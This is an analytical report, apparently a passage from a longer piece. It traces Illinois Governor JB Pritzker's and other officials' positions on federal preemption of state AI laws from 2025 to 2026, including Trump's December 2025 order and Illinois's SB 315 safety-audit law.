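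Neither of Raoul's examples comes from the four measures. A separate 2024 Illinois law, which he initiated, prohibits using AI to create child sexual abuse images. The House version's exemption for criminal penalties would have preserved any criminal provisions in that law. As for elections, HB 4875 exempts political campaigns from its ban on distributing replicas. His argument for flexibility is more convincing for future laws than for those Illinois already had. States can also loosen their rules as they learn more. For example, a later bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited research exemption from the therapy law.

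### Illinois's members of Congress

The state's delegation in the US House divided by party. Jan Schakowsky, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce subcommittee for consumer protection, called the moratorium "a giant gift to Big Tech," according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Commerce Proposes 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulations*. At a hearing on May 21, she said Congress "should be passing comprehensive federal legislation to protect consumers" (*Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky*, 2025). She objected that the bill removed state protections without providing federal ones.

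All three Illinois Republicans in the House voted for the budget bill. Only Darin LaHood of Peoria has a known position on the moratorium, which his office told Axios he supported. Mike Bost and Mary Miller did not answer Axios's questions about it, and their votes for the whole bill do not show whether they supported it. Eric Sorensen, a Democrat who represents other parts of the Peoria and Bloomington areas, voted no, according to NPR Illinois' *Reps. LaHood and Sorensen split on 'One Big Beautiful Bill Act' vote* (2025).

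LaHood disagreed with Illinois's Democratic officials, but not necessarily with the Republican state legislators who voted for the therapy ban. Those legislators could have supported the ban and still preferred that Congress write such rules.

### How the argument changed by December

Congress took up preemption again in the autumn, and Illinois Attorney General Raoul's argument moved closer to Schakowsky's. On November 25, 2025, he complained that Congress was trying to limit the states "instead of stepping up to create a regulatory framework." He and 35 other attorneys general asked Congress to work with them on federal protections. They could also point to newer harms, including chatbots that encouraged self-harm or held inappropriate conversations with children.

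On December 11, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and restrict some funding. Democratic state representatives Daniel Didech and Abdelnasser Rashid responded in statements that Capitol Fax published the next day.

Didech conceded the most. In *Illinois legislator vows that state ‘won’t be bullied’ by Trump executive order* (Miller, 2025), he said, "Many aspects of AI regulation should be addressed at the federal level," though he thought other rules reasonably depend on local needs. He objected to the order's method, which he believed unlawfully punished states by threatening money that Congress had guaranteed them. His position was more moderate than Morgan's in May and harder to dismiss as hostility to any national standard. But he did not say which rules belong at which level, a question a federal law would have to answer. He also said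 that Illinois's laws "do not impede innovation," although HB 3773 would not take effect for another three weeks.

Rashid, a chief co-sponsor of HB 3773, made no such concession. He accused Trump of "writing a blank check to corporations" and named algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, privacy invasions and job losses as reasons for states to act. He recalled joining unspecified "bipartisan efforts urging Congress not to preempt state regulation of AI" and said they had succeeded because AI's harms were undeniable. The appeals had been bipartisan, but the Senate's July vote had more complicated causes. Unlike the moratorium, the December order did not need a vote in Congress.

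## What did Pritzker himself say and do?

There is no known public statement by Pritzker on the moratorium from May, June or July 2025. He may have lobbied senators privately, or made a remark that nobody published. But a Democratic governor could easily have objected in public. Hochul did so in one paragraph of a letter about other parts of the budget bill.

Pritzker attacked the budget law, though not over AI. According to Reed (2026), in *Pritzker pitches policy playbook for Democrat-controlled Congress*, he called it "the big ugly bill" on November 4, 2026, and asked Congress to repeal parts of it, particularly those that took food aid and Medicaid from millions of people. The Senate had removed the moratorium before the law passed, so this criticism is not evidence of what he thought about the moratorium in 2025.

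The AI laws he signed in 2024 and 2025 are slightly better evidence. Some other Democratic governors were more cautious. Bloomberg Law's *Democratic Governors Seek AI Middle Path Policy Under Trump* reported in January 2025 that the governors of California, New York, Connecticut and Colorado were less eager to regulate AI than their states' lawmakers. Pritzker was apparently willing to sign AI laws, but signing a popular bill is much easier than fighting Congress over it.

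### The defense bill and the December order

In November 2025, supporters of preemption turned to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense policy bill every year, so it is a convenient place to add provisions that might fail alone. *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes the plan as adding a provision to limit states' ability to pass AI laws. Raoul and other attorneys general sent their November letter during this attempt.

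Congress had enacted no such limit by December 11, when President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had pointed out the main weakness of this approach on December 8, writing that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action," though Congress could in theory. The order therefore relied on lawsuits and money.

Trump's executive order gave the US attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The task force could argue, among other things, that a state law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempted it. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had made the commerce argument on December 9. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge,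 countered in comments reprinted by Miller that states regulate interstate commerce all the time. He cited a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's rules for pork even though they affected farmers in other states. His argument seems especially strong for a law like HB 3773, which covers workers in Illinois.

The order also revived Cruz's idea of using broadband money to discourage state AI laws. It required the Commerce Department to announce within 90 days that states with "onerous" AI laws could not receive BEAD's "non-deployment funds," roughly the money left after building networks. The restriction applied only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law," so a state could contest it in court. The order left the administration to decide which laws were onerous, whereas under Cruz's text Congress would have defined which laws put a state's money at risk.

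Finally, the order called for a draft federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft was supposed to exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, according to The Center Square's *Trump outlines AI order, calls Pritzker ‘totally unreasonable’*. The last exemption might have protected another Illinois law, HB 1859, which restricts community colleges from replacing human teachers with AI, but it is unclear whether it would have protected HB 3773 or the therapy ban.

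At the signing, Trump said companies needed to get approvals from one source and could not go to California, New York and places like "Illinois with Pritzker, who's a totally unreasonable person." The complaint did not fit Illinois's laws very well, since none of the four measures at stake in 2025 required a company to get approval before selling an AI product. Sacks gave a better reason for singling out Illinois when he said that states had passed over a hundred AI bills and that a quarter of those were in California, New York and Illinois.

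A spokesperson for Pritzker responded to the order in a statement to Capitol News Illinois, a nonprofit news service. This is the office's earliest known response to any of these federal efforts. The spokesperson called the order "unlawful" and "a blatant federal overreach," according to IPM Newsroom's *Illinois leaders ‘won’t back down’ following Trump’s order limiting AI regulation*. The office also called the broadband condition "reckless" and said it "doesn't protect anyone but the wealthy."

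The spokesperson defended Illinois's laws as "responsible, bipartisan steps" at a time when generative AI was spreading misinformation and raising concerns about mental health. The therapy ban, which no one voted against, fits that description well. In the statement, the spokesperson did not explain why the order was unlawful or say whether Pritzker would accept preemption by Congress, which raises a different legal question. The office said it was still reviewing the order.

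### Were Democratic governors silent?

Some observers thought Democratic governors had responded weakly to the order. Truthout's *Why Are Dem Governors Staying Silent About Trump’s Attack on State AI Laws?* (2025) drew on reporting by David Moore and Donald Shaw of the news site Sludge, published the day after the signing. They found that OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies had sent lobbyists to the Democratic Governors Association's annual meeting in Phoenix the weekend before. The governors who reportedly met with them included Newsom, Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, Andy Beshear of Kentucky and Wes Moore of Maryland.

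Moore and Shaw contrasted these governors with the 17 Republicans who wrote to Congress in June, and with Cox, DeSantis and Sanders, who kept objecting through the autumn. Truthout's article does not mention Pritzker. It reports no evidence that the lobbyists asked governors to keep quiet about the order, or that anyone agreed to, so the timing at most suggests a connection.

Pritzker's response is more fairly called "muted" than "silent", because his office did accuse Trump of breaking the law. But it did so only after Trump had signed the order, in a spokesperson's statement to one news service, which took much less effort than the Republicans' campaign. DeSantis had objected three days before the signing, and the Republican governors had written while the Senate was still debating the moratorium. The charge of silence fits Pritzker best in the summer of 2025, when a public objection might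 have reached senators before they voted.

### Pritzker in the spring of 2026

By March 2026, Pritzker was speaking about AI in his own name. CBS News' *Gov. JB Pritzker fears about impact of AI on everyday life* quotes him as expecting that "everything is going to be turned upside down" within about three years. He warned that the worst effects would come if nobody planned for them, and added, "I have not heard anybody in Washington advancing a plan."

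The White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence that same month. The framework, which followed from the December order, recommended federal legislation in seven areas, including child protection, workforce development and preemption, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Pritzker may have spoken before it appeared, or may have thought it did too little to count as a plan.

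The framework said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development," as Fox News reported, because development crosses state lines and affects national security. It objected to laws on the use of AI mainly where they unduly burdened something that would be legal without AI. HB 3773 might have passed that test, since employment discrimination is illegal with or without software. But Illinois lawmakers were already working on a bill about AI development.

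### SB 315

Pritzker signed that bill, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. GovTech reported that it had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. It passed despite what Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard* describes as a warning from the Trump administration to states to stand down. Other states ignored the warning too. Fortune (2026) reported in June that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them from Republicans.

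The law applies to the largest AI developers. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, puts the threshold at more than $500 million in annual revenue, for models trained with massive computing power. These companies must:

- publish a framework explaining how they identify and assess "catastrophic risk";
- report incidents that could cause harm to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
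- pay for an independent audit every year.

The law mainly covers disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property damage above a threshold, which Dougherty gives as $1 million and Pluribus News as $1 billion. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because Illinois modeled its law on California's, which uses $1 billion, and an ordinary warehouse fire can cost more than $1 million.

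No other state required annual audits. New York's version required a single audit, when a developer first became large enough for the law to cover it. The Illinois law also protects workers who report safety concerns. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue, so the law probably depends more on publicity than on fines. The law takes effect on January 1, 2028.

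SB 315 would have had almost no chance of qualifying for the exceptions to the House bill's moratorium, because it regulates AI models directly and imposes documentation requirements on their developers. Pritzker could still have signed SB 315, but Illinois could not have enforced it until 2035.

At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation." He thought they had not because many of them were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation." Around the same time, he wrote on Bluesky that states had to act where the federal government would not, and called the law "the most protective in the nation."

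Pritzker's explanation for Congress's inaction is too simple. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies the law was meant for, endorsed it before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a state Senate committee in April that the federal government was still best placed to lead on safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could together "create a de facto national direction of travel." Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states have about 20% of the country's people and 40% of its AI market.

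Other companies were less happy. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee on May 20 that the bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, worried instead that the audits would be too narrow. He said the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company could follow a weak one and still release something dangerous.

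If Wisor is right about what the audits cover, Linero's objection is somewhat weaker, because checking whether a company kept its written promises takes less judgment than deciding whether a model is safe. But vague promises would still be hard to audit, and Illinois has about a year left to decide how auditors should handle them.

Critics also said that the law harms innovation and "picks winners" (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*). The law does treat companies differently, but it puts the extra work on the biggest ones and leaves startups alone until they grow. The 2025 complaint that a few large states set rules for everyone is more serious. It applies much better to SB 315 than to the state's earlier AI laws, because SB 315 regulates the models themselves and its backers hoped it would act as a national standard.

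On September 22, Pritzker followed up the law with an executive order creating an Illinois AI Cabinet, a group of outside experts who will advise the state on AI incidents and on protecting public infrastructure. His office said the order responded to "the lack of federal action" and to another industry whistleblower's resignation (Miller, 2026, *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards*). At the time, he was also calling on Congress for national regulations (Carson, 2026, *Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation*).

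### The November 2026 agenda

Pritzker made his most detailed request to Congress on November 4, 2026, the day after he won a third term and Democrats won control of Congress. His *Fighting for Illinois: The Day One Agenda* contains about 200 proposals for the new Congress. Miller (2026) noted in *Pritzker unveils 'Day One' agenda for Congress* that he was considering a run for president in 2028, so the agenda may also have been meant for voters outside Illinois.

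The State of Illinois' announcement, *Gov. Pritzker Releases “Fighting for Illinois* (2026), says Pritzker "renews his calls on Congress" to "implement AI guardrails." The same sentence also covers the war in Iran, the minimum wage and abortion rights. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming* (2026) gives more detail, describing the proposal as a comprehensive federal framework for digital protection that addresses privacy, AI safety and data centers.

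It is not clear whether the framework would let states keep stricter rules. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Suppose Congress required large developers to publish safety frameworks but did not require audits. Illinois could keep its annual audits, the part of SB 315 that no other state had, only if the federal law were a floor. Pritzker's pride in having the most protective law in the country suggests that he would prefer a floor, but no known statement of his settles the matter.

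Pritzker could reasonably oppose the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and also ask for a federal standard, as many of the moratorium's opponents did. The moratorium would have taken protections away from people in Illinois, while a federal standard could extend similar protections to people in every state.

Pritzker would face a harder choice if Congress offered a federal standard weaker than Illinois's in exchange for preempting state laws. Polis and Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, both said in 2025 that they would leave at least part of the subject to Congress. In his known statements, Pritzker does not say what he would trade or which subjects he would leave to Congress.

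### Federal preemption at the end of 2026

Congress already had one such trade before it, the three-year preemption draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) called it one of a growing number of federal AI frameworks and reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

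The American Civil Liberties Union, unions representing teachers and flight attendants, and the consumer group Public Citizen all opposed the draft. Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026) reported that J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said it "strips states of their authority to respond to real harms" and doubted that Congress would ever write the promised safeguards. Branch's first point was too broad, since the draft treated general laws, such as those on civil rights and labor, differently from laws on AI development. HB 3773 would therefore have had a reasonable chance of surviving. SB 315 would have been much more vulnerable to preemption, and a three-year ban starting in 2027 would have kept Illinois from enforcing it until 2030.

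Any bill that the current Congress does not pass will expire in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. Trump could still veto what that Congress passes. When a reporter asked Pritzker on November 4 how much of his agenda could become law under Trump, he answered that the president "might be willing to talk to Democrats" after the election and might agree with parts of it. The two sides would have to settle what happens to state laws on AI development, the kind Pritzker has just signed and the White House wants to stop.

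The December 2025 order may still affect Illinois in the meantime. SB 315 does not take effect until 2028, but the task force could already challenge HB 3773 and the therapy ban, which are both in force. Dougherty's account of the July signing mentions no federal lawsuit over the state's AI laws and no loss of broadband money because of them, but that is only weak evidence that neither had happened by then. It is unclear whether either has happened since.
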